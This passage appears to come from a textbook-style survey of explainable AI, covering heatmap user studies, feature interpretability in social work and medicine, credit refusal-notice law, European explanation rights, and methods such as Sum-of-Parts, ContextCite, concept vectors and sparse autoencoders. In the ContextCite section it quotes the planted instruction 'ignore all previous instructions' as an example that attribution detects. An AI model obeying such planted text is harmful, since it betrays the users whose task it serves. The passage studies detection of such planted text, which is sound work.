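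The data better fit a different condition, which is that the user can see how the highlighted part differs between the classes. Snow and leaf veins meet this condition, but the ears of two similar foxes may not. Seeing the difference is enough to predict a model's answers, but to catch its mistakes, the user must also know what the right answer depends on. Most people know this for a lorikeet but not for a mountain dog. Names can help with both tasks because they connect what users see to what they already know, but no trial here changed only the names. A direct test would teach half the participants the botanical terms for leaf patterns and give everyone the same heatmaps.

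### What a failed trial leaves open

An explanation may fail to help because of the features it uses, but also because of the display, the task or the model. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), a study of radiographers and students, reports lower accuracy than expected and suggests the test conditions as a cause. Participants used their own devices, which don't show X-rays as well as hospital screens, and saw the images one at a time without being able to go back. A heatmap that fails under these conditions might still help in a clinic.

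Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. But the gradient was among the most helpful methods in the leaf task, so a method that is useless for one task may still help with another. Nguyen and colleagues also estimate that participants' prior knowledge of a class accounted for about 1 to 6 points of accuracy, and they couldn't control how much participants knew about dogs.

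Fel considers two possible reasons for the failures in complex tasks. Attributions may reveal too little, or the model may use a strategy too unlike human reasoning for any heatmap to convey. He pursued the first idea with methods that extract concepts. For the second, he trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right answer. These networks adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate. If that holds for other tasks, some apparent heatmap failures come from networks that rely on the unreadable patterns that Carter and Ilyas and their colleagues studied.

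A trial could separate some of these causes by using a network whose rule the experimenters know. Half of the participants would see a heatmap drawn by hand to cover only the part of the input that the rule uses, and the other half would see the attribution method's heatmap. If only the first group succeeds, the attribution method is at fault. If both groups fail, a more accurate heatmap wouldn't have helped them.

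## Feature explanations in credit, medicine and social work

Most of the trials in the last section took a model's features as given and compared ways of showing people the scores. When an agency or a company uses a model, somebody also has to choose the features and decide how to describe them. Zytek and colleagues describe five projects in which they explained models to experts, such as social workers and surgeons, who had no training in machine learning. In all five, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

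### Social workers and 400 features

In the child welfare project, social workers screened reports of possible abuse to decide which to investigate, and a model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The model was a lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. It took more than 400 hand-made features from demographic data, criminal records and earlier reports to the agency. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers and social scientists for a year, and ran user studies in which screeners saw each feature's contribution alongside the score.

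Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation, even though the model was additive and its features had names in ordinary English. Some features were worded confusingly, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but seemed unrelated to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid. One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents significantly lowered the predicted risk, and couldn't imagine how that would protect a child.

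She wanted to know about families, but the contribution described only the model. Missing birth dates might lower the score because agencies have little information about families they have rarely dealt with, though this is a guess that the contributions can't confirm. Better wording wouldn't have helped her, because she already understood what the feature measured.

### When experts want the raw data

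In the heart surgery project, the models predicted five kinds of complication after an operation. Six clinicians, averaging 17.5 years of experience, saw SHAP contributions for features computed from medical records. They found some aggregated features, such as a patient's mean heart rate, harder to interpret than the original signals. A pulse that stays at 80 and one that swings between 50 and 110 can have the same mean, but surgeons would not regard them as equivalent. The researchers therefore displayed the original signal with the contribution.

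This helps a surgeon judge the patient, but it also gives her a new way to misread the model. If the model received only the mean, it can't have responded to a sudden drop that she notices on the graph, so she might agree with the prediction for a reason that played no part in it.

Security analysts also preferred raw data. Their model was built to detect malware that generates long lists of internet addresses, one of which the attacker registers to communicate with it. Its features included the number of failed address look-ups and how random the addresses were, but the analysts needed to see the addresses themselves to decide whether an alarm was real. Teachers of online courses, however, found broad concepts more useful, such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched with homework attempts. Satellite operators wanted to know which values were real measurements and which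 ones software had filled in.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that calling a feature "interpretable" is too vague, and propose a list of separate properties.

| Property | Meaning | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with what the model predicts | Developers, theorists |
| Model-compatible | The model can run on it without an error | Developers, theorists |
| Model-ready | In the exact form used in training | Developers, theorists |
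| Readable | Uses words or codes the user knows | Decision-makers, people affected |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the user would naturally put it | Decision-makers, people affected |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the user can reason about | Decision-makers, people affected |
| Meaningful | The user has reason to believe it relates to the outcome | All users |
| Abstract concept | Combines raw data into an idea from the user's field | All users |
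| Trackable | The user can trace it to the raw data | All users |
| Simulatable | The user could recompute it from the raw data | All users |

People who review a model's fairness may need either kind of feature, depending on their expertise. Simulatability here applies to a single feature, whereas Lipton's simulatability applies to the whole model. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it isn't simulatable because it could be a trend or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

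Feature 17 from the credit example is predictive and model-ready, but the borrower can't read it. The missing birth dates are understandable but not meaningful. According to Zytek and colleagues, the child welfare screeners needed meaningful, understandable and human-worded features, while the surgeons needed simulatable ones.

Developers can supply some of these properties without changing the model. They can write "the child has no siblings" instead of "the child has siblings: FALSE", undo the rescaling of a number, or group ages into infants, toddlers and teenagers. Zytek and colleagues also suggest adding up closely related features, such as referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. In a linear model, developers can add up the contributions too, but the total can hide a conflict. If one kind of referral contributes +6 and another −5, a screener who sees +1 for "referrals" will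 think they hardly mattered. Developers have to choose meaningful features to begin with, because changing how a feature is displayed can't make it meaningful.

All this evidence comes from the experience of the people who built the tools, and they don't report how often each kind of confusion occurred. Watching people at work can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as screeners stumbling over the word FALSE. But Zytek and colleagues report no comparison of decisions made with clear and unclear features, so their observations can't show that clearer features lead to better decisions about children. Such comparisons seem to be rare. The team reviewed 106 papers published since 2015 that mention interpretable features, and only one had directly measured how interpretable the features were in a user study.

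### How a lender picks its reasons

In 1976, long before SHAP values existed, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to explain refusals. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision or tell her how to get them. Stating that she failed to reach the passing score is not enough.

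The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice can give "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

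With a points system, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors where she fell furthest below it. The commentary allows the lender to use the average for all applicants or for only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice between these baselines can change the reasons the lender reports.

The applicant from the first section has an income of 40, three late payments and a score of 635. Suppose the pass mark is 660, and people who just passed have an average income of 54 and three late payments.

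| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 100 | 20 | 108 | 28 |
| Late payments | −45 | −15 | 30 | −45 | 0 |

Her main problem is late payments when she is compared with all applicants, but her only problem is income when she is compared with people who just passed. If two of the late payments were the bank's mistake, correcting them would raise her score to 665 and she would get the loan. A notice that listed only income would give her no reason to check her payment record.

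The lender could check either reason by running the formula again. If she had one late payment, like the average applicant, she would score 665. If she had the income of applicants who just passed, she would score 663. Either change alone would reverse the refusal. This test shows that the stated reason is real, but not that the lender has mentioned every way to pass.

More complex models don't assign points to each factor, so a lender might use SHAP scores instead. It then faces the same choice of baseline, along with problems from interactions and correlated features. For example, if retraining swaps the ranks of two correlated features, one may replace the other in the top four.

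### Opaque models and unfamiliar data

The CFPB issued two documents on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they couldn't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. A footnote added that methods for explaining a model after training only approximate it, so lenders would have to validate the explanations' accuracy, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models.

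The other document, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), was about how lenders word their reasons for refusing or cutting credit. Many lenders use the bureau's sample form, a checklist (reproduced by CustomsMobile) with entries such as "Bankruptcy" and a line for other reasons. The bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest entry when it wasn't the real reason. If a model refused someone because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

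The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including both circulars, which are listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought explained that the bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He raised no specific objection to either circular. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal may not be final.

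The withdrawal didn't change the Act, the regulation or the commentary. For instance, the warning about the nearest entry comes from an appendix to Regulation B, and the 2023 circular only quoted it. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. Lenders therefore still owe applicants accurate and specific reasons, though they have less official advice on what that means for a complex model. The bureau has also said it is reducing enforcement.

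Others can still enforce the duty. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer law, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled a case against Earnest, a student lender. The office alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate and non-specific refusal notices, and that its scoring model had used the cohort default rate, a measure of how many of a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

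A borrower wouldn't expect her college's default rate to be an input. A notice that gave "education" as the reason would suggest something about her own studies, but the rate describes other people who attended the same college. "Default rate of your college" would be accurate, and she could look it up, though she couldn't change it. The commentary accepts factors whose relevance is unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". American law requires reasons to be readable and accurate, but not necessarily meaningful, in the terms of Zytek and colleagues.

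Scores bought from outside suppliers are harder to explain because the lender may not know what they measure. TruEra's *CFPB circular on black-box credit models* describes a bank that dropped two useful predictors, an "under-banked flag" and an "economic stability indicator", from a new model because nobody there knew how the supplier calculated them. TruEra had a commercial interest in the subject and doesn't name the bank, so the story is weak evidence of common practice. It does show that a company may accept some loss of accuracy to remove a feature it can't explain.

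The problem is harder with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network learns to compute as a summary of something complicated, such as a year of bank transactions. Suppose a lender's network turns each applicant's transactions into 64 numbers, a linear formula scores them, and the seventeenth lowers our applicant's score by 30 points. "Coordinate 17" describes exactly what the formula scored, but she can't interpret it. "Transaction history" is understandable but as vague as "purchasing history". "Payments to betting shops" would be specific and understandable, but the lender would need evidence that those payments lowered her score.

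The lender could get that evidence by tracing the contribution back to the transactions, for example by scoring each of several hundred payments and adding up the scores by type of shop. The totals would depend on how the lender grouped the payments, just as grouping words changed their credit in the earlier three-word example. A better test would be to remove the betting payments, run the whole system again and see whether the applicant passed. That would support a statement about betting shops even if nobody could say what coordinate 17 means in general.

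### A right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to know how a company has used their data, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

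The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy the requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

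Scores such as SHAP's can't reliably provide the suggested explanation, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for small changes. The lender can answer the court's question by running the model with changed data. Our applicant would have passed with an income of 52.5 or with one late payment. This explanation doesn't depend on an average or on how the lender divides joint effects, but the lender still has to choose which changes to report. It would also work for the embedding, as long as the lender changed the transactions rather than the coordinate.

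The court ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. National law can't require that trade secrets always come first.

The GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other European law doesn't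 already provide it. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties on high-risk systems, but the new dates don't automatically apply to Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties.

Neither text specifies which method a lender should use. A list of main factors might satisfy the phrase "main elements of the decision", but it would be a poor answer to someone who asks what would have changed the outcome. Courts will have to decide how closely an explanation must fit the individual case.

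### The case against explanations in medicine

Doctors need an explanation to help them decide whether to act on a prediction before anyone knows if it is right. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods can't assure doctors that a prediction is right for a single patient. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the prediction. People tend to assume that the influence came from the features they would have looked for themselves, so the map can reassure a doctor about a prediction that is wrong.

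They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals. Medicine already treats some drugs this way. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades because they have good evidence that it relieves pain, though they only partly understand how. On this view, a doctor should base her trust in a model on its record with patients like hers rather than on a picture that accompanies one result.

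The later trial with a deliberately biased model supports the warning, since heatmaps recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost. But validation can miss faults too. If every test hospital marks its scans in the same way, a model that relies on the marks will pass, just as the horse classifier seemed accurate until researchers looked at its heatmaps. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find such faults, but they object to using explanations to justify a decision about one patient.

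Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption may cover a tool that bases its advice on a patient's age and blood pressure. It excludes programs that analyse medical images, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray classifier won't exempt it.

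### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for avoiding the problem by not using opaque models for serious decisions. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one person in ten gets an explanation that doesn't fit their case and can't tell that it doesn't.

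Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short set of rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Defendants can check whether a rule applies to them and whether the court has counted their earlier offences correctly.

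*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* describes why some lenders disagree. They argue that combinations of many decision trees predict more accurately and so reduce losses, and that regulators accept explanations computed afterwards. The COMPAS example can't settle this, because it comes from one prediction problem with a few strong features. A lender could train both kinds of model on its own data and compare the losses. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is strong, because the lender could give applicants the actual calculation.

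A more basic limit is that a readable formula needs readable inputs. The child welfare model was linear, but its features still confused the people who used it. Even a short formula would have puzzled the same expert if it had contained the missing birth dates. Rudin could reply that a formula with 400 features is too long to count as interpretable, and a shorter one would certainly have been easier to check.

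For images and text, choosing a simple model hardly helps. Anyone can inspect the weights of a linear image classifier, but each weight applies to a single pixel, not to an ear or a shadow on a lung. The additive model in the earlier example of static had the same problem. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for tables with well-chosen columns. For pictures, she recommends networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, so the explanation refers to a beak or a wing.

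## Attempts to replace input features with more meaningful parts

Besides the networks that Rudin recommends for pictures, researchers have tried replacing pixels and tokens with parts such as groups of features, whole sentences, and units inside the network. These parts should mean something to the reader, but their scores should also be faithful to the model and similar when someone repeats the analysis.

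### One score for a group

Suppose a model multiplies three yes-or-no features, so its output is 1 if all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0). You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, judge a list of scores by restoring some of the features to a blank input and comparing the change in output with the scores of those features. If S is the set of restored features, x_S is the resulting input and αᵢ is the score of feature i, the insertion error is

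|f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ|, summed over the features i in S.

A group's score counts only if all its features are back in place. The table gives the error for three explanations of the product.

| Features restored | Output | Scores 0, 0, 0 | Scores ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | One group of three, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one (3 sets) | 0 | 0 each | ⅓ each | 0 each |
| Any two (3 sets) | 0 | 0 each | ⅔ each | 0 each |
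| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 1 | 3 | 0 |

No three separate scores fit every row. Restoring one feature alone does nothing, so each feature must score 0, but the scores must also add up to 1 when all three are restored. The Shapley scores of ⅓ have a larger total error than scores of 0 because they fit the full set but not the six smaller sets.

You et al. also define a deletion error, which starts from the complete input and removes features. Removing one or more of the product's features changes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores of the removed features should always add up to 1. With three separate scores, the lowest possible total error is 2, when each score is ½. The single group again has no error, because its whole score is lost when any of its features is removed.

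To find out how well separate scores can do in general, You et al. write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Every linear program has a paired problem, its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original's value. They apply this to sums of two overlapping products, of which the smallest example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. At the input (1,1,1), the best separate scores are 0, 1 and 0, with a total insertion error of 2. Scoring the groups {1,2} and {2,3} at 1 each gives no error.

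They computed the lower bounds for up to 20 features and found that the bounds grew roughly exponentially, which they present as a conjecture. For deletion from a single product, the growth can be worked out directly. With an even number of features, the smallest possible total is the number of ways to choose half of them, minus 1. That is 5 for four features and 184,755 for 20.

These totals overstate the problem, because the number of subsets grows even faster. The average deletion error per subset falls from 0.31 with four features to 0.18 with 20. For two overlapping products with 18 features, giving every feature a score of 0 would produce a total insertion error of only 128 across 262,144 subsets, so a low total is little evidence that an explanation is useful. The more important result is that no set of separate scores can be right for every subset, even for an AND of two features.

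Scoring groups of features instead of single features can avoid this error. You et al. prove that if a polynomial's terms use m different sets of features, at most m groups are needed to explain it with zero insertion and deletion error. Each group receives the value of its term. For yes-or-no features, these are the interaction terms from the earlier expansion, so the lender's penalty would be assigned to income and late payments as a group.

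The theorem doesn't guarantee a short list of groups. An OR of 20 features has a non-zero interaction term for every non-empty set of them, so an explanation with no insertion error needs 1,048,575 groups. Groups are therefore a poor way to explain features that can replace one another, though they are compact when features only have an effect together.

### The Sum-of-Parts model

A trained network doesn't come with a list of its terms, so You and colleagues built a model that learns which features to group. It has three components:

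f(x) = c₁h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + c_m h(g_m ⊙ x).

The group generator takes the whole input and produces the masks g₁ to g_m, each of which keeps 20% of the features and sets the rest to zero. For images, the features are small square patches. The backbone h, an existing network with frozen weights, makes a prediction from each masked input. The group selector then gives each prediction a weight c. Many of these weights are zero, and together they add up to 1. Training adjusts the generator and the selector using only the correct answers, so no one has to label groups.

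The researchers' website, DebugML, shows how an earlier version combines the parts. For a photograph of a goldfish, the backbone predicted "hen" from the group with the largest weight, which contributed 0.3398 to that label. Two groups that covered most of the fish together contributed 0.3404 to "goldfish", so the model chose the correct label by a narrow margin.

The next table compares the model with the original networks and with simpler methods that predict from part of the input. ImageNet-S is a set of photographs with outlined objects, and MultiRC is a reading test. For SHAP and LIME, the network received only the 20% of features with the highest scores. FRESH uses a network's attention weights to choose features, and BagNet adds up predictions from fixed patches. Overlap is the area inside both a group and the object's outline, divided by the area inside either one.

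| Model | ImageNet-S errors | Overlap with object | MultiRC errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.7% | – | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.63 | 36.6% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.39 | 45.5% |
| LIME | 32.7% | 0.36 | 47.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | 0.46 | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | 0.31 | – |

Sum-of-Parts had the fewest errors of the models that explain themselves, although the RISE method, which isn't in the table, equalled it on MultiRC. The comparison is uneven because Sum-of-Parts could use up to 20 groups, while SHAP and LIME had one. The accuracy of Sum-of-Parts levelled off at five groups. With two groups, its error rate was about 33%, which is 6 percentage points higher than with five and no better than SHAP's with one.

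The weighted contributions always add up to the output, so they are faithful to Sum-of-Parts, but not to the original network, which made about a third as many errors on ImageNet-S. A hospital that kept the more accurate network would have an explanation of a different model. For each group, the explanation gives the backbone's prediction from a fifth of the picture, but not how the backbone got from those patches to "goldfish" or why the generator chose them.

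Because the generator sees the whole picture, it could reveal the label through the shape of the mask, for example with a cat-shaped hole. You and colleagues tested for this by training other models to predict the label from the masks alone. A convolutional network was right 0.1% of the time, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. A linear model reached 2.6%, so the masks carry some information, but far too little to explain the accuracy.

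The evidence that people can use the groups is weak. In a test with 100 pictures, three online workers per picture saw groups for four possible classes and picked the class they thought the model had predicted. The uncertainty was so large that no method was clearly best. The paper's experiments don't test whether a second training run would produce similar groups.

In cosmology, the model had to find parts that experts already had names for. The inputs were simulated maps of how matter is spread across the sky. From each map, a network predicted Ω_m, the average density of matter, and σ₈, a measure of how unevenly matter is distributed. Cosmologists distinguish voids, which are large regions with little matter, from clusters, which are small and dense. On average, voids had a weight of 50.7% in predicting Ω_m and 41.5% in predicting σ₈, while clusters had weights of 34.0% and 28.5%.

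The finding that voids have more weight agrees with earlier research on low-noise maps, but You and colleagues point out that voids also cover much more of the sky. The finding about clusters is less secure, because in the earlier version that DebugML describes, clusters had more weight for σ₈ than for Ω_m, the opposite of the published result.

The names also depended on thresholds that the researchers chose with cosmologists. A group counted as a void if more than 60% of its pixels, as well as its total, were below the average density. It counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were over three standard deviations above average. A "cluster" could therefore consist mostly of something else, but the weight still applied to the whole group.

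### Groups that experts would recognise

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), developed with specialists, measures whether groups of features match the parts that experts use. Its six datasets contain maps of matter, simulated observations of supernovae, polite and rude messages in four languages, emotional comments from Reddit, chest X-rays, and pictures from gallbladder operations.

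Their FIXScore gives each pixel or word the average quality of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, then averages these scores over the whole input. For the two medical datasets, a group's quality is its best overlap with any annotated structure, such as the liver. The other datasets use formulas designed with experts. For example, a group of words in a message scores well if its words are close in meaning to a category such as apologies.

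| How the groups were made | Surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Random pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts | 0.028 | 0.118 |

On the surgery pictures, leaving the picture whole scored higher than every method of dividing it. The scoring formula helps explain why. Suppose one organ fills 46% of a picture and is the only annotated structure. The whole picture overlaps with it by 0.46, so every pixel scores 0.46. A perfect outline of the organ gives 46% of the pixels a score of 1 and the rest 0, which also averages 0.46. A perfect outline therefore scores the same as no outline, so the score is a poor guide when the annotations leave out much of the picture.

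Larger parts weren't always better, since in both text datasets single words matched the experts' categories more closely than phrases or sentences did. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.551 and every other method except CRAFT scored between 0.548 and 0.559, so that test hardly distinguished these methods from random grouping or from each other.

Whatever formula it uses, FIXScore measures only whether the parts are meaningful, so a perfect outline of the liver would score well even if the model ignored the liver. The X-ray results also depend on a program. Jin and colleagues found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines, so they had a trained network draw the outlines. *T-FIX* (2025) extends the idea to written explanations.

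Another approach is to name the parts before computing any scores. *PCEvE* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that assess drawings of people. Psychologists use such drawings in tests of children's development. A detector finds parts such as the hair, eyes and hands. The method then covers every possible combination of parts with the average pixel value, which gives 128 versions of the drawing if there are seven parts, and uses these versions to compute a Shapley value for each part. For a model that guesses whether the person who made the drawing was female, it can show that the hair contributed most.

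Readers no longer have to work out which part a patch of colour covers, but they can still misunderstand why that part mattered. Psychologists also consider how hard a child presses the pencil. If a network relied on pencil pressure, covering the hair would remove heavy strokes, so the hair would get a high score. The list of parts has no entry for pressure, so the explanation would always name a body part.

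### Sentences as parts

A language model that answers a question from a set of documents may read thousands of tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences in those documents instead of the tokens. Like LIME, it removes random sets of parts, here sentences, and fits a linear model to the results.

For each shortened version of the documents, the method computes the probability p that the language model would produce its original answer, and converts it to the log-odds, log p/(1 − p). It then fits a linear model to the log-odds, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores. In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 shortened versions were enough. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

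Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the sentences it ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the answer more than removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well for one model but badly for the other. The method's scores were also good at predicting the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

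Some answers still depend on how sentences combine. Two sentences can get the same weights whether either one is enough for the answer or both are needed, as two features did under OR and AND. To find out whether a single faulty sentence could change the answer, someone would have to remove it and run the model again.

A high score also doesn't mean a sentence supports the answer. A sentence the model has misread may score highly because it caused the error, which makes the scores useful for finding the source of a mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that language models were better at checking their own answers when they received only the top-ranked sentences. The method also ranked planted instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. A person can read that sentence and see the problem at once, so in this case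 using a larger part made the explanation both faithful and easy to understand.

### Finding interactions among many words

When a question combines facts from several documents, explaining the model's answer requires scores for sets of words as well as single words. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, so testing each one is impractical. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few of these interactions are large. It borrows a technique from error-correcting codes, which can locate a few wrong symbols in a long message without checking every symbol. The method masks features in designed patterns, runs the model on each masked input, and uses the outputs to work out which sets have large interactions.

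*SPEX* reports better predictions of the model's output than other methods on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, and says it is the first method of its kind to scale to more than 1,000 features. The method can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and it may still need too many runs of a model that takes a lot of compute. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to find the interactions with fewer runs.

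It is less clear how much people gain from the results. *SPEX* lists this as an open question, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "persistent semantic gap". The usual check compares the sets of words the method finds with the facts annotators marked as supporting the answer. These annotations are a flat list of words, whereas an interaction describes how words combine. Agreement shows that the method found relevant words, but not that a reader would understand the combination or that people combine the words in the same way.

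The words in such a set may not make sense together, even though each one is readable. "Not" and "enjoyable" form a pair with an obvious meaning. If the method returned "the", "1987" and "however", the reader would have no usable reason for the model's decision.

### Concepts in place of features

Kim and colleagues, whose user experiment showed how hard heatmaps are to read, proposed testing directly whether a network uses a concept. To test whether a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, runs them through the network up to one layer, and records each picture's activations, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier gives a direction from the random pictures' activations towards those of the striped pictures,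 called the concept activation vector, v.

The method then measures how the zebra score h changes when the activations a of a zebra picture move slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v.

The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9, even if each effect is tiny. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores could be due to chance.

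On the captioned pictures from the user experiment, these scores closely followed how much the networks relied on the captions. The method also showed that an eye disease model's "mild" grade depended on a sign that a doctor associated with the next stage, so the doctor could identify the error without examining pixels.

The reader can understand the concept because she chose it, but the vector may represent something else. If the pictures of stripes are mostly close-ups of fabric, the vector may partly represent "fabric" or "close-up". The method also gives no information about concepts that nobody thought to test.

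*Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) tries to translate an explanation into several readable features at once. One example is a model that judges the attractiveness of celebrities from photographs, where the goal is to score properties such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". A program can detect these properties in a photograph, but ordinary SHAP also needs a way to turn such properties back into a photograph, because it has to run the model on a version of the person who isn't smiling.

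Latent SHAP avoids creating that picture. It uses many altered photographs whose model outputs and readable properties are both known. It estimates the output for a combination of properties by averaging the outputs for these photographs, giving more weight to those with similar properties. It then computes Shapley values from the estimates.

This can give credit to a property the model doesn't use. Suppose the model responds only to brightness, and its output is 1 for a bright photograph and 0 for a dark one. If 80% of the comparison photographs with a smile are bright and 20% of those without a smile are, the estimated outputs are 0.8 for smiling and 0.2 for not smiling. With equal numbers of both, "smiling" gets +0.3 although the model ignores it. Conditional SHAP had the same problem with the property tax. Bitton and colleagues test their method on artificial data for which the reverse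 translation exists, so they can compare the results with ordinary SHAP. For the celebrity photographs, they can only judge whether the explanations look sensible.

### Parts learned from inside the network

A sparse autoencoder looks for parts inside the network without a list of concepts. Single neurons are often poor parts, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's activations a as a combination of units from a large learned set:

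z = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Dz + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z lists how active each unit is, and â is the reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises |a − â|² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so only a few units respond to any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 units. Many of these units responded to something a person could name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

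Researchers can then explain an output by the units that were active. A simple way to estimate a unit's contribution is to multiply its activity by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity. Integrated Gradients also works. Both methods are applied to units as they were to pixels, so they still need a baseline, usually zero activity, and still have to divide joint effects among the units.

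In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced such contributions through several layers, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When their model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, units related to Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with units related to California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas units contributed to the original answer, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the answer they had predicted. They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

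### Whether learned units are the true parts

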